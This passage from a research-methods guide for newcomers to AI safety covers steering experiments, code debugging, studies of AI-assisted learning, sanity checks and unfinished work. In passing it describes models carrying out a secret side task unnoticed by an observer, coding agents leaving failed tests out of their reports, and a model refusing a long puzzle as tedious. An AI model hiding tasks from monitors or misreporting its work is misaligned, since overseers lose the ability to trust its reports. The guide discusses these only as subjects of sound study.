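| 8 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 9 of 40 |

At a strength of 4, the average rises by 1.4 points. To see whether chance could explain that, she subtracts the unsteered rating from the steered rating for each opening. If the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 2.2, the standard error of their average is

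2.2 / √40 ≈ 0.35.

The increase is four times as large as that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The random vector makes almost no difference at this strength, which suggests that the effect depends on the direction of her vector and not just on the disturbance.

The highest rating is at a strength of 8, but most of those continuations just repeat words like "wonderful", which she would have missed if she had looked only at the ratings. If she had tried only a strength of 0.5, she might have seen no effect and decided that steering doesn't work. Nanda warns that results depend heavily on the strength, so learners should try many values. A newcomer is more likely to remember that warning after being misled by a bad choice than after just reading it.

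She should then ask why the vector works. Suppose she rereads her prompts and notices that most of the happy ones are about parties and most of the sad ones are about hospitals. Her vector may just make the model write about parties, which the rater considers happy. She can test this by writing new pairs in which both prompts share a topic, such as a birthday party that went well and one that nobody came to, and building a second vector from them. If the second vector also raises the ratings, mood becomes the better explanation. She can't copy the answer from a tutorial, but she already has the code, so the test takes perhaps another hour.

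A coding agent could do the whole exercise from a paragraph of instructions, but Nanda recommends that people learning a new library write the code themselves and use a chatbot only as a tutor. The newcomer could write the code for the first vector this way and let an agent build the second.

### When to stop

A newcomer who has started running experiments can still lose weeks by staying with one that teaches her nothing. Nanda's rules of thumb depend on the size of the project:

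- **Before a run:** if an experiment will take more than 30 minutes, she first looks for a faster way to get the same information.
- **In a mini-project:** after two or three approaches that each taught her nothing in two hours, she can choose another problem.
- **In a longer project:** after five hours without learning anything, she tries another approach. After two days, she seriously considers dropping the project.

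An experiment that refutes a newcomer's guess isn't wasted time, because it has taught her something, but four hours spent installing software usually are wasted. She also shouldn't give up at the first difficulty, because then she would never learn to get unstuck. Nanda suggests reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt, or setting a five-minute timer and listing everything that might be happening.

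According to Nanda, it is fine for a newcomer to pause a project for half a day to learn some background. If the half day turns into a week, she has probably gone back to studying, and she should run the smallest experiment she can with what she already knows.

### Signs that the gap is closing

A newcomer who logs her hours can see whether she is running more experiments, but she could fill those hours by repeating tutorials. It is a better sign if most of her reading now starts from a question that came up in an experiment. She should also be able to name a belief that a result has changed in the past two weeks. If she has repeated several published methods, at least one probably failed at first, and she should be able to say what was missing from the paper or wrong in her own setup.

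A newcomer still has this gap if she always needs one more course before she can start running experiments, has been improving the same plan for a month, or has many results that have never changed her plan.

A mentor can check for this gap in fifteen minutes by giving a newcomer a claim from a recent paper and asking for the smallest experiment that could count against it. Newcomers who mostly read tend to propose a large study or ask for more papers, while those who have run a few dozen small experiments usually suggest a model, some prompts and a comparison, and predict the result. The mentor can then ask the newcomer to run the experiment and bring the result the next day.

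## Writing code that holds up

Once a newcomer has chosen a small experiment, she has to write code that runs it correctly, ideally by the next day. Employers who complain of weak engineering may mean any of several problems, and each needs different practice. Some newcomers take hours to find a bug. Others finish quickly and don't notice that the program did the wrong thing. Some polish code they will soon delete, or build two months of work on a script that nobody else can run. A newcomer may write good code alone but get lost when she has to change one part of a program that hundreds of people share.

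### Slow debugging and silent errors

People who debug slowly usually guess. Suppose a program turns a list of requests into a probe's accuracy in eight steps, and the accuracy is no better than chance. A newcomer could change the layer, then the prompt, then the fitting method, rerunning everything each time. If she inspects the data after the fourth step instead, she learns which half of the program contains the error. If there is only one error, three such checks are enough to find it. She can also debug with five prompts instead of two thousand, so each run takes seconds.

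Silent errors are more dangerous than crashes because the program finishes and produces a plausible number. The wrong prompt format, described earlier, is one example. The table lists others, with checks that take a few minutes.

| Silent error | Effect on the result | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The program pads short prompts with filler so that it can process them together, then reads activations from the filler | The probe looks weaker than it is | Run one prompt alone and in a group, and compare the activations |
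| The model doesn't stop after its answer and invents another question | The grader may score the wrong answer | Read 20 complete outputs |
| Failed requests come back empty, and the program counts them as compliance | The model seems to refuse less often | Count the empty outputs |
| Sorting the prompts leaves the labels in their old order | Accuracy falls to about chance | Print ten prompts beside their labels |

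For the third row, suppose a model refuses 30 of 34 harmful requests, or 88%, and another six requests fail because of a bad connection. A program that counts those six as compliance reports a refusal rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%.

Ethan Perez suggests a check for anyone training a classifier in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. With two possible labels, a model that always gives each one a 50% chance has a loss, or average penalty, of

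−ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

If a trained binary classifier's cross-entropy loss on new examples is above 0.69, its probabilities are worse than predicting 50% every time. The labels may be wrong, or the model may have become too confident. Perez recommends checking accuracy as well, because either measure can improve while the other gets worse.

A newcomer can also draw the wrong conclusion from code that works perfectly, but she needs different checks for that.

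### When quick code is enough

Newcomers can start from Perez's rule when deciding how carefully to write code. He favours speed by default, but wants collaborators to improve their code once they notice its poor quality is significantly slowing the project.

A rough calculation can help with this decision. If tidying the code takes *C* hours and saves *s* hours per experiment, it pays for itself after

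C / s

experiments. Six hours of tidying that saves 15 minutes each time pays off after 24 experiments. That is too many for a three-day mini-project, but a two-month project could easily reach it. The calculation leaves out errors, which are another reason to tidy code that other people will use.

*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, one researcher's account of working with Claude Opus 4.8, recommends five properties for experiment code. The same settings should always give the same output, and a run that fails halfway should resume without repeating finished work. Anyone should be able to see what is running and what has failed. The program should save its outputs for reuse, and it should be easy to find out how each saved file was made.

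A beginner doesn't need all five for an afternoon's work, but I would still keep the last one and save the settings and code version with every plot. Otherwise she may find a striking plot two weeks later and not know which prompts produced it.

### Research roles and production roles

A small experiment needs a few hundred lines of code that one person understands and a mentor can run. Frontier companies need more, but how much depends on the role. MATS distinguishes people who explore new safety methods from those who build those methods into products. Product work takes senior engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and MATS says nobody can study it from outside these companies. Since the companies mostly fill such jobs internally, MATS fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially with a speciality such as evaluating language models.

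A newcomer without industry experience would therefore gain little from preparing for production work. But she can't ignore large codebases if she wants a research job at one of these companies. yams and colleagues point out that nearly everything the companies do relies on code they wrote themselves, and that good code is easier for the next person to extend. If she wants to join a very small organisation instead, she should first learn to run experiments quickly.

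### Whether AI assistants raise the bar

Newcomers can now hand much of their coding to AI agents, but MATS concluded from its interviews that this may raise the standard people have to meet. Employers said juniors often accept badly designed code from an agent that senior engineers would correct. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build entire features by themselves. An engineer who supervises such an agent has to recognise a bad design before the rest of the program depends on it.

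In September 2025, Neel Nanda wrote that the fellows he had mentored six months earlier were strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of the difference to better language models. The later group may also have been stronger to begin with.

These observations are compatible because Nanda was judging a few months of research, whereas an employer has to maintain the code for years. An assistant can help a fellow get better results and still leave code that others would not want to take over.

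*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* gives an example of successful delegation. The researcher thinks of an experiment, and an agent runs it on a rented computer and writes a report. Most of the researcher's effort then goes into reviewing the agent's work. A newcomer can copy this routine in a day, but she may not know what to look for when she reviews the work.

### What experiments have found

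Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI assistant helps them code. They recruited 52 people who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

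The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of a possible 27. That is a difference of about 15%, though the paper reports it as 17%. The effect size was 0.738 (p = 0.010). If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the average person without AI would have outscored about 77% of the people with it. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

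The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how this group learned more. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience. An experienced engineer learning her first interpretability library may therefore lose as much by delegating to AI as a beginner would.

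Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
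| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, which averaged roughly 65%. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

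A coding agent leaves less work to its user than a chat assistant does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edits the code itself. Fifty-four computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, some with the agent and others with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users built more accurate pages in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code (effect size above 0.80). Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

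All the students then added features to their pages without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from better pages. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot group did better.

Other experiments have found that AI can either harm or help learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several, mostly outside programming. In trials totaling 1,222 people, those who had used AI did worse once it was taken away, with an effect size of about −0.42. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most. In both cases,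 participants chose how to use the assistant, so comparisons between kinds of use have the same weakness as the comparison of Shen and Tamkin's six groups.

A trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students avoided this weakness by randomly assigning the kind of help they got. Students with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam than students without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. Fan concludes that the results seem to depend on who does the thinking, but that nobody has yet shown this to be the cause.

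*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) lists a 2023 trial in which a code generator helped novice programmers aged 10 to 17 complete tasks without making them worse at coding by hand later. It also lists METR's trial from early 2025, in which experienced developers were about 19% slower with AI on codebases they knew well, yet believed they were faster. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about speed today. The developers' mistaken belief is still a good reason for newcomers to time themselves.

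I think a newcomer can skip learning a plotting library that an assistant already knows, because she can see when a plot is wrong. But she can't see when a program has read its activations from padding tokens, and she won't think to check unless she knows how the program batches its prompts. None of these studies followed people for years, so they can't show whether newcomers who delegate now will be worse researchers later. They do give a newcomer good reason not to delegate what she is trying to learn.

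### A practice routine

A newcomer should start by choosing one task, such as saving a model's activations, and writing the code for it herself for two weeks, using an AI assistant only as a tutor. When she hits an error, she writes down what she thinks caused it and spends 20 minutes testing that guess. If she is still stuck, she asks for a hint before asking for the fix. The time limit matters because being left alone with a problem doesn't always help. Fan describes a trial in which students whose feedback only prompted them to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those told what to change. One junior developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) makes it a rule never to use a function without understanding the reason for it.

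She can delegate the rest if she can check it. Before she asks an agent for a piece of code, she writes down how she would know it was wrong. To check a program that counts refusals, she could label 30 outputs by hand and compare her labels with the program's. To check a page that displays transcripts, she only has to look at it. If she can't think of a check, she isn't ready to delegate that part. She should also ask for simple code, since Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their programs better when the agent wrote simpler code.

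When a result becomes important, newcomers should build the experiment a second time. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* recommends asking the AI agent for a single file that reproduces the main result and that the researcher can read from top to bottom. This is quick, but the agent may copy its own mistake into the new file. If an AI wrote most of the original code, Nanda advises reimplementing key experiments by hand before writing them up. Newcomers should work from their own description of the method, without looking at the old code.

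She then compares the two versions case by case. Suppose each one finds that a model gave 12 false reports in 40 tasks. If both flag the same 12 tasks, she can be fairly confident in the code. If they share only seven, each version has flagged five tasks that the other didn't, and the matching totals were a coincidence. She should read those ten transcripts to find out which version is wrong.

The last part of the routine is to contribute to a codebase that other people maintain. Employers suggested to MATS that training programmes give fellows access to large shared codebases, where they could practise submitting pull requests (proposed changes that somebody reviews). A newcomer outside such a programme can do this with an open-source tool she already uses, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. She picks a small reported bug, reproduces it, and traces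 the program from her command to the line that fails. Then she changes as few lines as possible and adds a test that would have caught the bug.

An agent could probably find the line faster, but she is practising the search. She will also learn from the reviewer why the project does things a certain way. *Verification-Conditioned Use* reports that in 12 of 13 interviews, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. She shouldn't submit code she can't explain, since a volunteer may have to spend an evening working out what it does.

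A newcomer with ten coding hours a week might spend three writing code by hand, five running experiments with an agent's help, and two working on a shared codebase. Nobody has tested this division. As she learns each technique, she can start delegating it to the agent and practise another by hand.

### How a mentor can judge understanding

A working program used to be reasonable evidence that its author understood it. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web development built better pages with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone's pages were good. The stronger students still did better on questions about their own code. A mentor who looks only at the program may therefore be unable to tell a newcomer who could repair it from one who couldn't.

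*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) warns that novices may seem most capable when they are least able to check the work. Newcomers may also stop asking basic questions, as the junior developers did, so a mentor can't assume that silence means they understand.

Simply telling people not to use AI won't solve the problem. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants used it even after an explicit warning. A mentor will learn more from 20 minutes of looking at the newcomer's own code together, with the assistant switched off. He could ask her to:

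- explain why a particular function is there and what would go wrong without it;
- predict how the result would change if he altered one line, and then run it;
- find an error that he has put into a copy of the code;
- add a small feature, such as a second kind of refusal.

The planted error is probably the most useful of these, because Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. He shouldn't rely on the prediction alone, because Balepur and colleagues found that questions about the effect of a change were the only type on which people who had used the agent showed no clear disadvantage. Adding the small feature can also mislead him, since a well-built program is easier to extend, whoever wrote it.

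An interviewer can also ask about decisions that aren't visible in the code. In *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, Yong and Joseph tell applicants to expect questions about their design choices, surprising results, and what they would do differently. A newcomer who directed the work can say which alternative she rejected and why. If a coding agent made the choice, she may not have known about the alternative until the interviewer asked.

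A mentor doesn't need to require a newcomer to understand every line of code equally well. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes a researcher who checks exploratory work only for major mistakes, and verifies a result fully once other work depends on it. A newcomer doesn't need to read the code for a transcript viewer her agent wrote, but she should be able to explain every step that turns a transcript into a number in her paper.

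## Checking one's own results

Code that does what a newcomer intended can still lead her to a wrong conclusion, especially when she likes the result. If her probe scores 52%, she hunts for a bug until she finds one, but she tends to stop looking if it scores 97%. Over time, the errors left in her work are mostly ones that raise her numbers.

Neel Nanda tells learners that an exciting result is more likely to be false than a dull one, because few true findings are exciting. Suppose one in ten of a newcomer's ideas is right. Her experiments come out positive for 80% of the right ideas and, through bugs or luck, for 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 ideas, she will see 8 true positives and 9 false ones, so her first positive result is slightly more likely to be false than true. If she then runs a check that 90% of the true results pass but only 20% of the false ones, about 7 true and 2 false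 results remain, and she can be about 80% confident in a result that passed.

### Quick sanity checks

Lawrence Chan has three pieces of advice for junior collaborators, and the one he gives most often is to do quick sanity checks. One of his examples is about whether a model can carry out a secret side task without an observer noticing. A researcher might think weaker models get caught because they mention the task in their output. She can count how often phrases such as "hidden task" appear, and compare how often the observer catches the model in outputs with and without them. If the rates are the same, something else is giving the model away.

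Chan also wants people to know the basic figures for their data, such as how many tool calls an agent makes, how many succeed and how long its reasoning is. He has worked on research in which the models' reasoning was accidentally turned off.

For algorithms and theory, he recommends tiny examples. When he helped teach an introductory AI course, running a search algorithm by hand on a graph with four points would have caught perhaps half of the bugs students brought him. The same trick works on definitions. Suppose a conceptual researcher calls the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

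D(P, Q) = Σ p · ln(p / q),

a distance between two probability distributions. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. A distance has to be the same both ways, so the name is wrong.

In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking at the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results. When a student showed him a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, he told the student that the model had probably seen the test data. His project also tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found coding, reporting or similar errors in all five, one of which was noticed because two systems had identical scores.

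Chan warns that these checks have to stay quick. Someone has taken the advice too far if they planned to spend five minutes but three hours later are still building a pipeline that has an AI classify every variable.

### A model that declined the task

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested language models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Above a certain number of discs, accuracy fell to zero. The models also reasoned for less time on the harder puzzles, which the researchers called counterintuitive. The researchers suggested that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

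In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan describes repeating the Tower of Hanoi test and reading the outputs. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then a wrong list of moves that it hadn't reasoned through. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list. With ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, it called the task tedious and showed that it knew the method. A program that checks only the final list would score all of these responses as failures. The transcripts also show why the models reasoned less. With 15 discs, the answer has 32,767 moves, and none of the models had room to write it.

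The scoring could also produce a sudden collapse in a model that did try. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 97% for 5 discs, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. A newcomer can tell these explanations apart by sorting the failed transcripts into those where the model declined, those where it ran out of room and those where it made a wrong move.

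Chan doesn't claim that the models could have written out thousands of moves correctly, and he allows that there may be a real limit on such work. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, defends the Apple result in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He acknowledges that many people also fail with eight discs, but says people invented computers to do large, tedious calculations for them. Chan answers that the same models can write a program that solves the puzzle. Reading transcripts can't settle their disagreement about what a test of intelligence should measure, but it can show that a score of zero at ten discs isn't evidence that the model didn't know how to solve the puzzle.

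Chan also objected that another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat, can't be solved for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. A commenter found a passage in the paper's appendix suggesting that the researchers may have used a bigger boat for those cases. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading, though the main text gave the size as three. If the commenter is right, the puzzle was solvable and only the description was careless. Anyone who finds a simple explanation for somebody else's result should check it as carefully as they would check their own results.

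### Saying precisely what the result is

Chan's second piece of advice, in *Common research advice 2 say precisely what you want to say*, is to write down exactly what one means. In a typical case, he reads a draft section with many paragraphs and five to ten figures and can't tell what the point is. When he asks, the researcher gives a clear, short answer that appears nowhere in the draft. He estimates that about half the people he talks to already know their point and just haven't written it down. He tells them to state it prominently and build the figures around it. If the claim is that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, the figure should plot length against ease of monitoring.

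People can overdo this by cutting context that readers need, or by simplifying a figure until it presents a claim without evidence. Chan's example is a chart that Masayoshi Son of SoftBank used to defend his investment in WeWork. It showed hypothetical future earnings and had no scale on the vertical axis.

A precise claim also helps the newcomer herself, because she can see how much evidence she has. Suppose she adds an instruction telling a coding agent to report failed tests honestly. It gives honest reports in 14 of 20 tasks with the instruction and 10 of 20 without. "The instruction makes the agent more honest" sounds like a finding. "Honest reports rose from 10 to 14 out of 20" makes her wonder about luck. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with *n* tasks each, is

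(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

Suppose a newcomer tests whether an instruction makes an agent more honest. The agent is honest on 70% of tasks with the instruction and 50% without it, but the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points. The instruction might help a great deal, do nothing, or make the agent somewhat less honest. If the agent were honest on 140 of 200 tasks with the instruction and 100 of 200 without it, the rates would be the same, but the interval would run from about 11 to 29 points, so she could be fairly confident that the instruction helps. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, she needs about 90 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

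The formula assumes separate tasks in each group. If she used the same 20 tasks both times, she should compare the two results for each task. In the best case for her, four tasks changed from dishonest to honest and none changed the other way. Four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight, so even that would be weak evidence. Running each task ten times also wouldn't be equivalent to testing 200 tasks, because she would learn more about those 20 tasks and little about others.

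The number of instructions she tried matters as well. If she tests 20 useless ones, each with a 5% chance of looking successful, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A newcomer who tries 20 versions of a method can report the best one if she says that she tried 20, but she should first test it again on new tasks.

### Asking why one more time

Chan's third piece of advice is to ask "why?" one more time than usual. Nearly all his collaborators can explain their main result, so he asks about the explanation. For example, someone might say people became attached to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with them). Chan would ask why other sycophantic models haven't inspired the same attachment.

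Someone who keeps asking questions indefinitely will never publish, and a new collaborator may take the questions as a sign of distrust. Many questions also don't matter. Chan usually goes two levels deep for a blog post and three for the central ideas of a paper, and favours questions whose answers could change the main conclusion.

The history of one method for making models forget shows what researchers can uncover by asking "why?" once more. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed a method, first called CUT, to remove knowledge that could help people build weapons while keeping everything else. They told a model that it was a novice in a hazardous subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. Then they trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous texts in the resulting direction. The table shows the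 results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Method | Hazardous biology questions (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 45.2% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 53.7% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 57.0% |

CUT clearly beat the three older methods used as baselines, but the comparison can't show why it worked. Li and colleagues thought their vector moved the model towards a novice's level of knowledge, and stated that this was more precise than using a generic direction. Testing such an explanation means changing one component and keeping the rest, in this case replacing the novice-minus-expert vector with a random one of the same length. The steering exercise described earlier included the same comparison.

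The team later renamed the method RMU, and that version uses a random vector. Nanda, who tells the story as a warning, says follow-up work found that a random vector did just as well, because the method depended on adding a vector large enough to break the model.

The follow-up work supports most of this. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that RMU becomes less effective in layers where the activations are larger than the chosen strength of the vector, so size matters. Pushing activations towards a random target also makes the model less confident about each next word, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* concludes that much of the effect is noise that makes the model incoherent on hazardous subjects, but that part of it goes deeper, so "broke the model" is slightly too simple. RMU's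 success shows that the vector doesn't need a meaning, but showing that both vectors work equally well would require running them at the same strength.

In the first version, Li and colleagues attacked the altered model to recover what it had forgotten, and it produced gibberish. A model with a novice's knowledge should give vague or mistaken answers in ordinary sentences. The attack itself might have caused the gibberish, but the result was still a good reason to investigate further.

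The case also shows how a claim can go beyond its evidence. The announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, described unlearning methods as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". A score near chance shows only that the model no longer picks the right answers. One of the developers later replied to critics that the paper had mostly considered attackers who can't reach the model's internals. The claim is easier to defend with that limit stated.

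A newcomer whose method has several parts can remove them one at a time to see which ones affect the result. Suppose her probe averages activations over all tokens, combines two layers and leaves out ambiguous training examples. The probe scores 88% with all three parts, 79% without the averaging, and still 88% without the second layer. She can then drop the second layer and have less to explain. If two parts do the same job, though, removing either one alone will change nothing, so she should also try removing both.

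A newcomer also needs a baseline that people would actually use. Nanda's example is that a steering vector should beat changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

### Examples chosen at random

Researchers cherry-pick when they show only the examples that support their claim. They often do it by accident, because the clearest example is the natural one to put in a figure. Nanda recommends adding randomly chosen examples, in an appendix if necessary. Newcomers should select these examples by computer before reading any, and keep them all.

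Reading twenty random outputs is enough to find common faults. If a fault affects 10% of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For a fault that affects 2%, the chance is only 33%.

Very small samples are weak evidence even without cherry-picking. Li and colleagues tried their attack on one question from each of two subjects and called this a qualitative experiment. If an attack fails on both of two attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 78%, because an attack with that rate would fail twice in a row 5% of the time.

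### Ten minutes or a day

The first checklist takes about ten minutes, and a newcomer can use it on any result before she acts on it:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the counts and the number of variants tried.
2. Compute the 95% interval.
3. Read ten random outputs, including some that the program scored as failures.
4. Look for empty answers, refusals, identical scores and scores of exactly 0% or 100%.
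5. Write down the most boring explanation that fits.

The second takes about a day:

1. Recompute the main number from the saved outputs with new code.
2. Repeat the experiment on new examples, with a sample large enough to settle the question.
3. Spend as long tuning the best simple baseline as she spent on her own method.
4. Remove each component in turn, and replace any supposedly meaningful vector with a random one.
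5. Read 50 random outputs and sort the failures by cause.
6. Ask why the result holds, then why that explanation would be true, and run the experiment most likely to refute it.

Whether the short list is enough depends on how much work relies on the result. Suppose one result in five contains a serious error, and the short list catches half of these errors. Using it then has a 10% chance of saving her from wasting the work that follows. If that work takes one eight-hour day, ten minutes of checking saves her 48 minutes on average. If the long list catches four errors out of five, it has a 16% chance of saving the work, so it saves as much time as it takes once about six days of work depend on the result. These rates are guesses, but she can replace them with her own after a few months of recording which checks found errors.

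The short list is therefore enough for most mini-projects and deciding what to try tomorrow. She should spend the full day checking before she commits to a long project or publishes, since other people may then build on her mistake. For cases in between, Reiter's hour or two is a reasonable compromise. Neither list will reliably catch a kind of error she doesn't know about, so she should also ask someone else to look for flaws in the result, preferably before she spends the day checking it.

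## Showing unfinished work and asking for feedback

Many newcomers wait until their work seems finished before asking anyone to look for flaws. By then, they may have built most of the project on a mistake that someone else could have spotted in five minutes.

### Why newcomers hold back

The people who read a newcomer's work are often people who might hire her. If she shows a mentor a plot with an obvious error, she may worry that he will remember it when he writes her reference. Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, describes people who were too scared to apply for any technical research job after one bad conversation with a top researcher. People can feel this fear even when no employer is present. Beth Barnes, who was then running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she once almost had a panic attack when a friend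 gave her a mock coding interview.

Doctoral students describe similar worries. *Enhancing feedback practices within PhD supervision* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024) combined 86 qualitative studies and found that students often pretended to understand comments. One student gave an unhappy supervisor the response he seemed to want, because the supervisor would be writing the student's letters of reference. Few of the studies focused on science students, but the ones that compared disciplines found no particular differences.

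It is less clear how much this fear changes what people do. In *Risky business*, a study of medical students, interviewees described asking for feedback as valuable but risky, yet the survey data didn't support the idea that personal risk affected how much feedback students asked for. Students who expected feedback to be useful asked for more of it. So some newcomers may hold back because nobody has ever given them a helpful comment on a rough draft.

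Newcomers may also think senior people are too busy to give feedback, or be unsure what they are allowed to share. Someone on a fellowship may not know whether she can show a plot to a friend outside her mentor's team, so she shows it to nobody. A mentor can prevent this by telling her in the first week what she can share and with whom.

A newcomer attached to a single idea finds it harder to invite criticism, because she has nothing to fall back on. According to research on medical residents reviewed in *Translation and psychometric evaluation of composite feedback-seeking behavior questionnaire*, people who want to protect their egos ask for less feedback, and people defending their self-image ask for reassurance after doing badly. Someone who asks "Does this look okay?" is often looking for reassurance too.

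### How willing people are to help

Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, tested whether people can predict how others will respond to a direct request. Participants asked strangers on campus to lend them a phone, fill in a questionnaire or walk them towards the gym (Rigoglioso, 2008). They overestimated by about 50% how many people they would have to ask to get a set number of agreements. Charity fundraisers made the same mistake, and also underestimated the average donation by $17.

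Flynn and Lake's explanation is that people asking for help think about how much trouble it will cause but overlook how awkward it is to refuse. Participants also wrongly expected handing out a flyer to work better than asking outright. A newcomer who tells her mentor "the draft is in the folder" is making a similarly indirect request. She would do better to ask him to read it.

If people agree to a request partly because refusing is awkward, their agreement doesn't prove that they welcome it. But Zhao and Epley suggest in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* that people also underestimate how much others want to help.

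The results are very different for email. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had students make the same kind of request in person or by email.

| Request | Agreements expected | Agreements received |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, 10 strangers in person | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Questionnaire, 10 strangers by email | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Unpaid editing, 7 people in person | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Unpaid editing, 7 people by email | 4.1 | 2.4 |

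In the editing experiment, everyone had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar. Only 44 of the 210 people emailed filled it in, and the last row is an estimate based on those 44. People trusted the emailed requests less, which the students making them hadn't expected.

A later study came closer to asking for comments on a draft. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) describes how 490 people asked others to proofread half a page, and in one part of the study they asked their friends. Most still underestimated the advantage of asking in person. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary, they also underestimated how much better richer channels worked than email.

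These were small favours, and judging a research claim takes more effort than proofreading half a page. The email experiments used students, and the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Less Persuasive Than You Think Over Email* reports the researchers' caution that adults at work may behave differently. The experiments also only measured whether people agreed to help, so they don't show how useful the help was. The results give a newcomer good reason to ask the person at the next desk for feedback, but little reason to expect replies from strangers.

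Mentors tend to underestimate how much embarrassment stops people from asking for help, as potential helpers did in *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010). Flynn told Rigoglioso that an "open-door" policy is basically ineffective unless someone actively encourages people to use it. According to earlier research cited in Ford's *Doctoral Students' Help-Seeking Behaviors*, the students who most need help are also the least likely to seek it. A mentor could therefore ask each newcomer to come to every meeting with the plot they trust least.

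The working relationship with a supervisor may matter too. *Unraveling the Doctoral Experience* (Boisselier, 2024) surveyed 178 PhD students in France and found that those who communicated well with an involved supervisor sought help more effectively and were more confident in their research. But a single questionnaire can't show which came first, and confident students may find it easier to get on with their supervisors.

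### What a late flaw costs

Suppose the newcomer from the earlier example has ten weeks to study whether coding agents report failed tests honestly. In week one, she writes some instructions in which the user hopes for success and some that are neutral. Without noticing, she asks for a brief report only in the first kind. Agents given those instructions might leave out failures just to save space.

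All her later work uses these instructions. If she has to redo 70% of it, finding the flaw at the end of week *t* costs

0.7 × (*t* − 1) weeks.

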